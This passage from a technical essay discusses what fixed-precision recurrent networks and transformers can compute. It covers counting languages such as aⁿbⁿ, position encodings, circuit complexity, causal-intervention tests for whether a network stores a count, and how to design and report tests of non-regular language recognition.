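The other way is rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which many current language models use. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between them. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, show that the effect depends on whether the rotations repeat. If they repeat after a whole number of positions, the network can also test the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number, which lets it recognise strings of even length. It still cannot tell whether the number of a's is even when b's may come between them, because a symbol's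 position doesn't determine how many a's precede it.

The usual RoPE angles do not divide the full circle evenly, so the rotations never repeat. Jerad and colleagues find that these angles only help the network look back a fixed number of steps, within a range that depends on the precision. In their experiments, networks with specially built periodic angles handled longer strings in languages that need remainders. Networks with the usual kind of angles did not learn to handle longer strings in the language of even-length strings or the language of repetitions of ab, whatever base they used for the angles.

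A position encoding can also let a fixed-precision transformer recognise a language that is not regular. For example, an encoding that adds a single bit, 1 at the perfect squares and 0 elsewhere, would let it recognise the strings whose length is a perfect square. But whatever computes the encoding has to count the positions, so the unlimited counter would be outside the network.

### More bits for longer strings

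The share of a's gives a reliable count again if the precision grows with the input. Distinguishing ½ from ½ + 1/(2N) takes slightly more than log₂N significant bits, or about 20 for a million symbols.

Researchers usually express this difference in terms of circuits, which are networks of logic gates with a separate circuit for each input length. The class AC⁰ contains the languages that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can recognise with AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1, and it contains parity, which is not in AC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that transformers with a constant number of bits of precision stay within AC⁰. With logarithmic precision, transformers can go beyond AC⁰, because averaging n numbers of that precision requires majority gates, but they stay within TC⁰.

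AC⁰ contains aⁿbⁿ, so a network limited to AC⁰ is not necessarily unable to count. The circuit for strings of length 100 only has to check that the first 50 symbols are a's and the rest are b's. AC⁰ therefore contains some non-regular languages, though it does not contain every regular one. A constant-precision transformer can recognise every language in AC⁰ if its vectors can grow longer with the input, so the restriction to regular languages depends on fixed width as well as fixed precision.

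In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) compare two ways of adding bits, greater precision and greater width. Their transformers receive extra blank symbols after the input as working space, and a simple program builds the network for each input length. If the precision is constant and the width grows at least logarithmically, these transformers match AC⁰ exactly. If the precision grows, they match TC⁰, whatever the width. The same number of bits therefore lets a transformer compute more when the bits are in a single number than when they are spread over several, presumably because a single number can hold a precise average.

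### A construction for 10³⁸ tokens

16-bit numbers may still be precise enough for the input lengths in use. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) construct transformers that recognise any given regular language, including parity, up to a chosen length. They estimate that bfloat16 is precise enough in these constructions for contexts of up to around 10³⁸ tokens, the units of text that a language model reads. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real limit.

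The constructions avoid fine averages. Between layers, every number is −1, 0 or 1, and the network writes each position in binary across many entries. To run an automaton, the network combines the effects of neighbouring blocks of symbols. One layer works out what each pair of symbols does to every state, the next does the same for blocks of four, and so on. Fourteen such doublings cover 16,384 symbols.

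Each head has to look up one position, or several that hold the same value, so it doesn't matter how the weight is divided among them. The softmax always gives some weight to the wrong positions, but the error is at most 2ne^(−β), where n is the number of positions and β is the gap between the highest score and the next lower one. With a million positions and a gap of 20, that is about 0.004. After each attention step, a small feedforward network rounds any value within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 to that number, so small errors don't accumulate as they do in an LSTM's counting cell.

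This does not contradict the theorem about temporal logic. Li and Cotterell fix one network and ask about strings of every length, whereas Brösamle and Eckstein fix the length first and then build a network whose depth and width grow logarithmically with it. For 10³⁸ tokens, the base-2 logarithm is only about 126. Like the slot design for stacks, the construction needs new units when the limit rises, but only a few.

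A training experiment also suggests that the limit is size rather than precision. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out each step of a standard search. Six-layer models trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens did badly on the long ones. Adding two layers largely fixed this, while switching from bfloat16 to 32-bit activations made almost no difference. The experiment compares the two remedies directly, but on only one task.

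### Where does the system end?

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps give a fixed-precision recurrent network more time but no more memory, so they cannot enlarge the class of languages it can recognize. A transformer can attend to its own earlier text, so that text works like a tape that the transformer can extend but not erase.

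To simulate a Turing machine, the transformer writes one token for each step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the direction of movement. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer has to add up all the movements so far, find the last step when the machine was at that position, and look up what it wrote there. Adding up the movements is a counting task. Earlier constructions do it with a uniform average and therefore need logarithmic precision. Brösamle and Eckstein instead have the transformer write the position in binary at regular intervals, so the count is stored as digits in the text and no single number in the network has to hold it.

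Even with chain of thought, a fixed network that must handle inputs of every length is still limited. Qiao and colleagues prove that a fixed-precision transformer, even one that writes out its steps, cannot reproduce a machine whose answer is different for every number of repetitions of some input block. Ordinary arithmetic is an example, since 1+1+1+… has a different sum for every number of 1s. They argue that small attention weights round to zero and that the computed rotary positions eventually repeat. Jerad and colleagues, by contrast, treat the usual rotations as never repeating. Which assumption holds for a given system depends on how it calculates the angle at very large positions.

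The same issue is easier to see with tools. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (July 2026) proves that a recurrent network with a finite-memory tool is still finite-state. It describes the two together as one automaton, in which each state pairs a network state with a tool state. A tool with 1,024 states therefore adds no more power than about ten extra bits of memory would.

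This holds only if the network's commands and the tool's replies come from fixed, finite lists, and if the tool reads the input as a finite automaton would. Without these conditions, a tool with one bit of memory could store the right answer. If a language model pastes a whole string into a program that compares the number of a's and b's, the program does the counting.

An unlimited tape removes the limit, even if the network can only read, write and move along it one cell at a time. For aⁿbⁿ, the network can repeatedly cross off one a and one b until nothing is left. The paper's example is deciding whether two n-bit strings are equal. Without a tool, this takes at least 2ⁿ states, because the network must store the whole first string. The LSTM with three units and 2¹⁹² bit patterns therefore could not do it for strings longer than 192 bits. One small network with a tape can do it for every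 n. The result applies to recurrent networks and puts no limit on the time needed. Qiao and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that combine fixed-precision transformers with an external memory.

A bounded context window limits a transformer to finitely many states. If a model sees only the last 256,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^1,280,000 possible windows. If it also chooses each next token by a fixed rule, each window determines the next, so the model is a finite automaton even with chain of thought, unless it can store information outside the window.

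The window limits how much the model can hold at once, but not how long it can run. Brösamle and Eckstein also trained a larger model to stop at intervals, summarise the state of its search and continue from the summary alone. It was trained on Sudoku puzzles whose solutions took at most 4,096 tokens, yet it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between one million and nine million tokens each. This was possible because a hard Sudoku needs no more working space than an easy one. Counting needs more space as the input grows, but so little that a short summary could hold a very large count.

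## What distinguishes a counter inside a network from a long list of states?

A machine that recognises aⁿbⁿ up to n = N may keep a number, or it may have a separate state for every stage of every string, with nothing in common between the state for 37 a's and the state for 38. Both machines accept the same strings, so their answers can't distinguish them. They can still differ in size, in whether one rule covers every count, in how they respond when someone changes the count by hand, and in what they gain from more bits.

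### Size

The smallest complete automaton for aⁿbⁿ with n from 1 to N has 2N + 2 states, or 33,554,434 when N = 2²⁴. Its transition table has two entries per state, one for a and one for b, and each entry needs 26 bits to identify the next state. The table therefore takes about 1.7 billion bits, or 218 megabytes. The golden network counts just as far with three cells, 108 weights (3,456 bits in 32-bit format) and the three-state control.

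A network with 3,456 bits of weights can't contain an arbitrary list of that length, because there are far more such lists than settings of the weights. It must exploit some regularity in the list.

Theorists call this kind of advantage succinctness. Bergsträßer and colleagues measure a machine by the length of its shortest binary encoding, and they count every bit of a recurrent network's precision towards its size. One class of machines is exponentially more succinct than another if, for some series of languages, each language has a machine of size s in the first class but needs one of size at least 2^(c·s^d) in the second, where c and d are positive constants. If the gap is doubly exponential, the lower bound is 2^(2^(c·s^d)).

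They prove these gaps for fixed-precision transformers:

| Compared with | Transformers are more succinct by |
|---|---|
| Formulas of linear temporal logic | an exponential |
| Fixed-precision recurrent networks | an exponential |
| Finite automata | a double exponential |

The proof assumes unique hard attention, in which each head attends only to the position with the highest score and breaks ties by choosing the leftmost or the rightmost one. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct transformers with softmax attention are.

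The transformer in the proof checks a count that is written out in the input. For example, the input might list the binary numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on, with a separator after each. At each separator, an attention head attends to the previous one, and the network checks that the number has increased by one. A more elaborate version checks the complete run of a Turing machine that steps through every value of a counter with 2ⁿ binary digits. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with n, but the shortest string it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols.

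An automaton that accepts at least one string accepts one shorter than its number of states, so it needs more than 2^(2ⁿ) states here. A recurrent network needs more than 2ⁿ bits of memory. For n = 10, the automaton needs more than 10³⁰⁸ states and the recurrent network needs more than 1,024 bits.

This result is about checking a count rather than keeping one, because the digits are in the string. The gap is simpler for the LSTM counter, where each extra bit of precision adds a fixed amount to the network's size but doubles the number of states in the automaton.

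Size is a poor guide to whether a trained network contains a counter or a list, because the networks that people have trained count correctly only over short ranges. The GRU of Weiss and colleagues is correct up to n = 38, which requires 78 states and a table of 1,092 bits. Its recurrent matrices alone hold 300 weights, or 9,600 bits at 32 bits each. Their LSTM is correct up to n = 256, which requires a table of 10,280 bits, and its recurrent matrices hold 12,800 bits. Both networks are therefore larger than the lists they might contain, though encoding the weights in fewer bits might reverse these comparisons.

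A network's small size also doesn't show which regularity it uses. A shift register with only a few logic gates can step through 16,777,215 different 24-bit patterns. The circuit doesn't store a list of them, but they come in a scrambled order, so they don't look like a number that goes up by one.

### One rule for every count

A counter applies the same rule at every count, while a list has a separate entry for each count, so the entry for 38 is independent of the entry for 37. The golden network, for example, adds 1 to its cell whether the cell holds 3 or 3 million. One can test a trained network for this by recording how much the cell changes at each count, including counts that never occurred in training.

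In a counter, a given symbol must have the same effect on the count whatever the count is. Using a single formula isn't enough, because every recurrent network applies the same function R at every step, and R could still treat each value differently, as a table does. For example, in a leaking LSTM, an a changes the cell value c by 1 − (1 − f)c. With f = 0.9998, the step is 0.99 at a count of 50 and 0.90 at a count of 500. The test would therefore reveal the leak well before the network gave a wrong answer.

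In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) trained networks to read some number of demonstration tokens and a trigger, then produce the same number of response tokens and an end token. The numbers ran from 1 to 20, but 4, 9, 14 and 17 never occurred in training. The researchers analysed only networks with more than 99 per cent accuracy on a test that included the missing numbers.

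This is weaker evidence of a uniform rule than it seems. A network that reads five tokens passes through a count of four, so it did reach the missing counts during training, although the trigger never appeared at them. Numbers above 20 would have been a stricter test.

A count in binary digits may be uniform only up to the largest training value because, as Weiss and colleagues pointed out, training never uses the higher digits.

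The test has two weaknesses. Someone has to decide how much the steps can differ and still be treated as the same, and checking the steps up to some value doesn't establish what happens at the next one. In the golden network, for example, the step is exactly 1 at every count below 2²⁴ but 0 once the count reaches 2²⁴.

### Changing the count by hand

If the golden network has read ten a's and someone adds 5 to its third cell, the network needs 15 b's to return the count to zero.

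One success of this kind proves little, because the altered memory is identical to the memory after 15 real a's, and any network that recognises a¹⁵b¹⁵ would pass if given that memory. An arbitrary list of states has no single change that works everywhere. In the golden network, adding 5 to the same cell has the same effect whether the count is 10 or 10,000, and whether the network is reading a's or b's. A good experiment therefore varies the starting count and the amount added, and changes the count without changing the phase. This applies Chalmers's requirement that separate parts of a system play separate roles.

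The first difficulty with a trained network is finding the count. Weiss and colleagues plotted entries of an LSTM's memory that rise and fall as a counter should, but such entries may not be the ones that determine the network's behaviour. Grant and colleagues found two such entries in an LSTM with 20 units. When they copied both from one run into another, the network behaved as if it had the new count in only 39.9 per cent of trials.

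They had much more success with distributed alignment search, a method that learns where the count is:

1. Run the network on two strings, stop each run at some step, and record the two memories. For an LSTM, the memory includes both c and h.
2. Multiply both memories by a matrix Q, which rotates the coordinates so that one block of them can stand for the count.
3. Replace that block in the first memory with the block from the second, and rotate back.
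4. Let the network continue from the altered memory, and compare its output with that of a simple counting program after the same swap.

For example, a network that has read two demonstration tokens receives the count from a run that has read only one. It then reads two more tokens and the trigger. If the swap works, it gives three responses instead of four.

Grant and colleagues trained Q on 10,000 such swaps and left the network's own weights alone. They then scored it on new swaps, and a trial was correct only if the network got every token that the program determines right. They also tried a rival program, which keeps two separate counts that both go up and stops when they are equal. The last column gives its scores for the demonstration count and the response count:

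| Network | Demonstration and response tokens | Map | One count, up then down (%) | Two counts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Different | Rotation | 94.6 | 48.1 / 41.7 |
| GRU | Different | Linear | 99.1 | 91.7 / 92.2 |
| GRU | Same | Rotation | 37.0 | 25.0 / 40.2 |
| GRU | Same | Linear | 99.1 | 97.4 / 98.1 |
| LSTM | Different | Rotation | 99.3 | 54.2 / 53.7 |
| LSTM | Different | Linear | 99.3 | 98.5 / 98.6 |
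| LSTM | Same | Rotation | 95.8 | 86.0 / 80.1 |
| LSTM | Same | Linear | 99.2 | 98.5 / 97.0 |

With rotations and different tokens, both kinds of network behave as if they keep one count that rises and then falls. In a GRU with 128 units, however, the success rate of swaps fell fairly smoothly as the numbers got larger or further apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call the variable "graded", and note that small numbers are also more common in training.

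The transformers had no stored count to change. In two-layer transformers, Grant and colleagues replaced the first layer's output at the latest position with one from another run. The network continued as before in 96.4 per cent of trials, because it recomputed the answer from the tokens at every step. In a one-layer transformer without information about positions, they instead added further tokens' contributions to the sum inside the attention step. This is close to adding 5 to a count, and the end token moved as predicted every time.

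*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) describes another closely related experiment. The method fits a vector that represents one unit of count, adds a chosen multiple of it to a hidden state, and then runs the rest of the network. The fit controls for several other quantities that vary with the count, but according to the paper, this doesn't guarantee the vector isolates the count.

*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) removes a direction associated with stack depth from a transformer's hidden states and compares the effect with that of removing random directions. The altered states go straight to the output layer, without the transformer running again, so the experiment can show that the output layer uses the direction, but not that the network would continue counting from a different value.

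An intervention can also break the network. In *Repetition, Not Length* (2026), researchers patched a count into text-to-speech models. As a control, they copied the coordinate from a run with the same count, which should change nothing. In one model, this disrupted the output as much as copying a different count did, with a median shift of 0.246 for the same count and 0.217 for a different one. The researchers concluded that their method provided no evidence for or against a count. Without the control, they might have taken the failure to transfer a count as evidence that the models had none.

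A swap that gives the right output may still mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that interventions commonly push networks into states they don't normally reach. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) separates harmless cases, where the unusual part of the state has no effect on later steps, from "pernicious" ones, where that part produces the right behaviour through a mechanism the network never uses. Distance from normal states increases in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them. For a count, we can at least check directly by comparing the altered memory with the memory after the corresponding number of real a's. In the golden network, the two memories are identical.

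### Can a clever enough map find a counter anywhere?

In the table above, the GRU scored 37.0 per cent with a rotation and 99.1 per cent with a general linear map when the demonstration and response tokens were the same. A plot of its main directions of activity suggests that it doesn't count down. Its state moves in the same direction in both phases, at a speed that depends on the number it has to reproduce. Grant and colleagues therefore don't conclude that this network has a count in the way the others do, even though the linear map lets them control it as if it did.

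Causal abstraction has an extreme form of this problem. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding part of the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map between variables and parts of the network can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. This result resembles Putnam's argument that every object implements every automaton, but it is stronger because the map must also get the effects of interventions right.

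The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that different inputs produce different hidden states in every layer, that each possible output has at least one hidden state in every layer that leads to it, that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

In the experiments, even the last assumption did not matter. The task was to work out who receives an object in a sentence about two people. With a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues matched an algorithm perfectly to language models with random, untrained weights. They also matched it to small trained models that can't do the task.

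The second assumption fails for a fixed-precision recurrent network because the network has finitely many states and there are infinitely many strings, so some strings must share a state. Sutter and colleagues support the assumption with a proof for untrained transformers that does not account for rounding.

The golden network counts exactly, so its memory is the same after aab as after aaabb. No map, however complex, can recover from that memory whether the network has read two a's or three, which rules out the rival program with two separate counts. In an inexact counter, a leak leaves a slightly different remainder after each history, so this argument no longer applies. The networks trained by Grant and colleagues seem to retain such traces, since linear maps could change either of the two separate counts in more than 90 per cent of trials.

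Most replies to the theorem restrict the map. If we allow only rotations or linear maps, the proof no longer works, and the results depend more on training. In the largest language model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps fit almost perfectly only once training was complete, and the fit improved roughly as the model's own performance did. They find this suggestive but say they can't give a formal reason for preferring linear maps. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network is therefore a sensible control.

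A different restriction is that the map must work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map failed on names that hadn't occurred in its training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) bases its reply on this requirement. It accepts that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even under a contrived map, because the map lets someone control the network. But we usually want an explanation to predict what the network will do on inputs we haven't tried, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. For a counter, one could learn the map on counts up to 20 and test it on counts from 21 to 100.

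Simple maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network. The network's states differ along the first direction according to some property of the input, and moving the state along the second changes the output. A swap then turns a difference along the first into a movement along the second, although the network itself never connects them. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

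Their main example is the carry in two-digit addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used a slightly extended rotation to find a "carry" that controlled the tens digit. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, the model's accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so addition hardly depended on them. This isn't quite conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

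A network's state might contain a trace of how many symbols it has read and a separate direction that delays the end of the string. An intervention could connect the two and appear to change a count, so it helps to test deleting the supposed count as well as changing it. If the network still matches a's and b's after the deletion, its real count is probably elsewhere.

### More bits, same weights

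Miller and Chomsky's comparison suggests a test that can also distinguish a counter from a list: add bits of precision and keep the weights the same. The golden network's ceiling rises with its precision, whereas a list of 512 states still has 512 entries, however many bits store each one. A ceiling that rises in this test is therefore strong evidence against a list.

A negative result is harder to interpret, because a wider format can make a real counter worse. Suppose we reduce the golden network's gate inputs from 127 to 18. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gates still round to 1, and the network counts to 16.8 million. In 64-bit arithmetic, the forget gate stays about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ below 1, so the count loses a little at each step and is off by one near n = 8,100. Doubling the number of bits lowers the ceiling by a factor of about 2,000. An experimenter can avoid this by giving the extra bits to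 the cell and leaving the gates' rounding unchanged.

Trained networks fail far below the limit of 32-bit numbers, so extra bits may make no difference. If so, we can conclude that the weights set the limit, but not whether they encode an inaccurate counter or a list of states.

### When the extracted automaton keeps growing

Researchers can extract an automaton from the network instead of looking for a count. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), a learning algorithm runs the network on selected strings and builds an automaton that matches its classifications. When the automaton and the network classify a string differently, the algorithm uses that string to build a larger automaton.

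For an LSTM trained on balanced brackets with letters in between, each new automaton accepted the balanced strings up to a greater nesting depth than the last. *Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (2019) found a similar structure in a network whose output depends on nesting depth. Without its negligible weights, the extracted automaton recognised balanced brackets up to a certain depth.

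How fast the smallest automaton grows with nesting depth shows what kind of memory the strings require. For one kind of bracket, the automaton has 12 states at depth 10 and 13 at depth 11. For two kinds, it has 2,048 states at depth 10 and 4,096 at depth 11. Adding one state per level suggests a counter, doubling suggests a stack, and growth that stops early suggests an ordinary regular language.

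Growth can also have other causes. One of the later automata from the 2017 experiment no longer corresponded to any limit on depth, which the paper attributes to overfitting. A method that groups a network's memory values very finely may also misclassify the remainders from a leak as new states.

In *The Calculi of Emergence* (1994), the physicist James Crutchfield proposed a way to handle models that keep growing. One starts with the simplest class of machines and fits a model to the data. If the model grows without limit as the data increase, one looks for a regularity in how successive models differ and uses it to define a richer class, in which a single finite machine covers the whole series. For aⁿbⁿ, raising N by one adds one state to the chain for the a's and one to the chain for the b's, always with the same transitions. Replacing both chains with a register gives the three-state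 counter machine.

In a fixed-precision network, the growth must eventually stop. Crutchfield's rule therefore gives a reason to prefer the counter as a description, much like Savitch's argument from shorter descriptions, but it can't show that the network would count forever.

The smallest automaton also can't distinguish a counter from a list, because it depends only on which strings the network accepts. A counter and a list with the same range produce the same series of automata.

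### Three machines compared

The table applies the four criteria to the golden network, the GRU of Weiss and colleagues, and a lookup table with the same correct range as the GRU:

| | Saturated LSTM, 32-bit | GRU, correct up to n = 38 | Lookup table for n ≤ 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 108 weights against 33,554,434 states | More than 300 weights against 78 states | All 78 states listed |
| Uniformity | Same step at every count below 2²⁴ | Doubtful, since errors increase with n | None, since every entry is separate |
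| Intervention | Adding 5 requires five more b's | Untested, but GRUs on a similar task followed 95% of swaps | Depends on how the entries are numbered |
| Scaling | Ceiling rises with precision | Untested, but 32 bits are already ample | No change |

The saturated LSTM is a counter by all four criteria, up to a limit that its number format sets.

A lookup table can pass the intervention test within its range if its states are numbered in order. Suppose the states for the a's are numbered from 0 to 38. Adding 5 to the current number then moves the table from the entry for ten a's to the entry for 15, and it requires five more b's. If the states were numbered randomly, adding 5 would lead to an unrelated entry. The ordered table is still recognizable as a list because each transition is a separate entry and there is no entry for 39.

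The GRU fits neither description neatly. Its size is no evidence that it has a counter, but it doesn't fail as a list would. Weiss and colleagues report that it accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ as well as aⁿbⁿ above n = 38, also accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺² above 97, and rejects aⁿbⁿ itself only above 198. A list that ended at 38 wouldn't be expected to accept 150 a's followed by 150 b's. The gradual loss of accuracy suggests instead that the network stores or reads a quantity less precisely as that quantity grows.

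By the strict definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, such a network implements only a program with the same errors built in. The paper allows that a simpler program, which the network follows imperfectly, may still explain more. For this GRU, that program would be an ordinary counter. Swapping counts between 39 and 198 would test that description. If the number of b's the GRU accepts changed with the swapped count, to within one or two, the GRU would have an imprecise counter.

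## How should a claim of non-regular recognition be tested and stated?

No finite list of test results can show that a network recognises a non-regular language. For any finite set of strings labelled "accept" or "reject", we can build a finite automaton that gives the right answer on every string, by giving each prefix its own state and making a state accepting if an accepted string ends there. Shallit (2000) explains in *Automaticity and Rationality* that for any language and any length, some regular language agrees with it on all strings up to that length. However, the smallest automaton that agrees may need more states as the length grows, and a finite test can prove a lower limit on how many it needs.

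### What a finite test can prove

Suppose a network accepts aⁱbⁱ for every i from 1 to N, and rejects aⁱbʲ whenever i and j are different numbers in that range. Then every automaton that gives the same answers has at least N states:

1. Take two different numbers i and j in the range, and suppose the automaton is in the same state after aⁱ as after aʲ.
2. Reading i b's from that state leads to a single final state, so the automaton gives the same answer for aⁱbⁱ and aʲbⁱ.
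3. The network accepts the first string and rejects the second, so the automaton disagrees with it. The N prefixes from a to aᴺ must therefore lead to N different states.

For N = 100, the test has 100 strings to accept and 9,900 to reject, none longer than 200 symbols. If the network gets all 10,000 right, no automaton with fewer than 100 states can match it, and the network's memory must hold at least seven bits.

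These tests cannot prove a higher limit, because an automaton with exactly 100 states passes them all. Its states form a ring, and it moves one step forward on each a and one step back on each b, accepting if it ends where it started. This wrapping counter also accepts ba and a string of 101 a's and one b. Another 99 tests rule it out by checking that the network rejects aⁱbabⁱ for every i from 2 to 100. If the network passes, the limit rises to 199 states, because the suffix abⁱ distinguishes the state after aⁱ⁻¹ from the state after aⁱb, even though bⁱ⁻¹ would complete either prefix.

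In *Automaticity III*, Glaister and Shallit give the general rule, which they credit to Kaneps and Freivalds. Two prefixes are n-dissimilar if some string can be appended to both so that each result has at most n symbols and exactly one result is in the language. The smallest automaton that agrees with the language on all strings of up to n symbols has exactly as many states as the largest set of pairwise n-dissimilar prefixes.

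Glaister and Shallit also prove a lower limit on the number of states in nondeterministic automata, which can follow several paths at once and accept if any of them succeeds. By their argument, the 10,000 tests also rule out nondeterministic automata with fewer than 100 states. Ruling out ordinary automata of that size takes only 5,049 of the tests, which check that the network accepts aⁱbⁱ and rejects aʲbⁱ for each pair with i smaller than j.

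An imprecise counter can still do well on the smaller test. The GRU trained by Weiss and colleagues wrongly accepts aⁿbⁿ⁺¹ starting at n = 39, but it accepts aⁿbⁿ up to n = 198. If it also rejects every string in that range with too few b's, it has at least 198 states. A network can therefore use much more memory than its first error suggests.

Repeating the test for larger N shows whether the lower limit on the number of states keeps rising. For a regular language, the smallest automaton stops growing at some length. For a non-regular language, it has at least (n + 3)/2 states for infinitely many lengths n, according to a theorem of Richard Karp that Shallit cites. In a fixed-precision recurrent network, the growth must eventually stop, so a test can only show that it has not stopped by the lengths tested. A network that uses a long list of states would pass as easily as one that uses a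 counter, so a claim about mechanism also needs the intervention tests.

### Recognition and prediction

Many experiments on counting test whether a network predicts the possible next symbols, not whether it recognises the language. Suzgun and colleagues treat a string as accepted if the network gets every prediction right, but they test only strings that belong to the language.

Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, object that formal language theory concerns machines that accept or reject. They therefore add an output that turns the network's last state into a probability of acceptance, and count a string as accepted if that probability is at least ½. They train the network on both correct and incorrect strings. Adding a prediction task during training helped in some cases, but training on recognition alone was most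 often the best choice.

How much a prediction test misses depends on the language. Suppose a network reads aⁿbⁿ for every n up to 100 and predicts the end of the string after exactly n b's, never earlier. If we treat a predicted end as acceptance, the network accepts aⁱbⁱ and rejects aʲbⁱ whenever i < j ≤ 100. These 100 strings are therefore enough to show that the network has at least 100 states. They don't show whether it would reject extra b's or a string such as abab, so a claim that it recognises aⁿbⁿ requires further tests.

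### Which strings to include

Random incorrect strings make a test too easy. A random string of 100 a's and b's almost never has all its a's first, so a network can reject it without counting. Butoi and colleagues generate half of their incorrect strings at random. For the other half, they insert, delete or replace a few symbols in a correct string and check that the result is outside the language. A transformer did worst on strings one or two edits from a correct one in the two languages where they measured this, although its training data contained many such strings.

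Near misses do not expose every fault either. On strings of a's followed by b's, a wrapping 8-bit counter errs only when the two numbers differ by a multiple of 256, which a few edits to a balanced string will never produce. A tester should also include strings that each suspected fault would make the network wrongly accept: 257 a's and one b for a wrapping 8-bit counter, 257 a's and 256 b's for a counter that stalls at 256, and aⁿbⁿ⁻¹ for one that leaks.

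A small automaton's score on a test shows how easy the test is. Suppose we use the method of Butoi and colleagues to generate a test for aⁿbⁿ with equal numbers of correct and incorrect strings. An automaton that only checks that the a's come before the b's would get roughly 85 per cent right, because it accepts all the correct strings, rejects nearly all the random ones, and wrongly accepts only about half of the near misses. A network that scores 85 per cent may therefore not be counting at all.

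On binary addition, for example, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM reached 92 per cent accuracy, and the only strings they misclassified had the right format but the wrong sum. An automaton that checked only the format would make the same kind of mistake.

Software can search for the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled strings. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) describes a method that first builds a tree of all the strings' prefixes. It looks for a large set of prefixes that must all lead to different states, and starts with that many states. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, then tries to assign every prefix to one of those states. If this is impossible, the method adds a state and tries again. One can fit such an automaton to the network's training strings and give it the same test as the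 network.

### Results by length

An average over many lengths can hide the length at which a network first fails. The best LSTM trained by Lan and colleagues got 77.3 per cent of the predictable symbols right on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 1,500, but its first error came at n = 73. A network that doesn't count can also score well on this measure. For n = 100, a network that predicted b at every step would get 99 of the 100 predictable symbols right, missing only the end of the string.

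The first error alone can also make a network look worse than it is. Suzgun and colleagues continue until the fifth error, partly because a network might fail on a string of length 7 and then be right on every string up to length 1,000. A plot of accuracy at each length shows both kinds of failure, provided there are enough strings at each length. Butoi and colleagues use about ten. If a network gets all ten right, its true error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. It takes about 300 correct answers to bring this down to 1 per cent.

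The accept-or-reject step also needs checking, because a network can keep the right count and still give the wrong answer. The tester should fix the acceptance threshold in advance and use it at every length. Recording the acceptance probability also helps. If it is 0.99 for aⁿbⁿ at n = 50 but only 0.6 at n = 90, the network will probably start making errors at slightly larger n.

Testers should train the network from several random starting points and report the result of every run. In one experiment, Butoi and colleagues trained ten LSTMs on parity. Their average accuracy was 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average measures how reliably training finds a good network, while the best run is evidence that a good network exists. A tester who picks the best run by its test score should test it again on new strings, because the score may have been due to luck.

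Finally, one can predict the length at which a network will fail at each of several precisions, then run the same weights at those precisions. The golden network should fail at 513 symbols in bfloat16 and at 4,097 in 16-bit floating point, and a few strings around each length are enough to check this. For a trained LSTM, the prediction can be calculated from its gates. If the forget gate is 0.9996 on every symbol, so that the count leaks slightly at each step, and nothing else is wrong, the count should be off by one near n = 50. An error there would be much stronger evidence for the leak if it had been predicted than if the leak had been proposed afterwards to explain it.

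### What a score over many lengths supports

The 2022 experiments of Delétang and colleagues are an influential example of testing by length. They averaged the share of correct output symbols over all test lengths, from 41 to 500, and counted a network as successful if the best of its ten runs scored at least 90 per cent. They used these scores to place each kind of network at a level of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the machine needed to recognise them.

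A network can meet the threshold and still fail on long inputs. On a task where guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, it could be perfect up to length 408, guess on everything longer, and score 90 per cent.

A network can score even higher and still make errors in counting. The LSTM scored 99.3 per cent at sorting strings of five kinds of symbol, which Delétang and colleagues took as further evidence that LSTMs can count. Sorting every string of 500 symbols correctly would be a strong result, because the network would have to distinguish about 2.7 billion combinations of counts. But a score of 99.3 per cent allows three or four wrong symbols in every 500-symbol string. If each wrong symbol is at a boundary between two kinds, the network may have sorted none of these strings correctly.

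The tasks also require the network to turn one string into another, whereas the Chomsky hierarchy concerns recognition. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they avoided recognition because there is no general way to choose a sufficient set of incorrect strings. The difference can affect the results. One task is to follow a series of moves around a ring of five positions and give the final position. The simple recurrent network and the LSTM both scored 100 per cent on it, but neither got above 93 per cent in the version of Butoi and colleagues, which asks whether a stated final position is correct. The two experiments also differ in network depth and training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the change of task.

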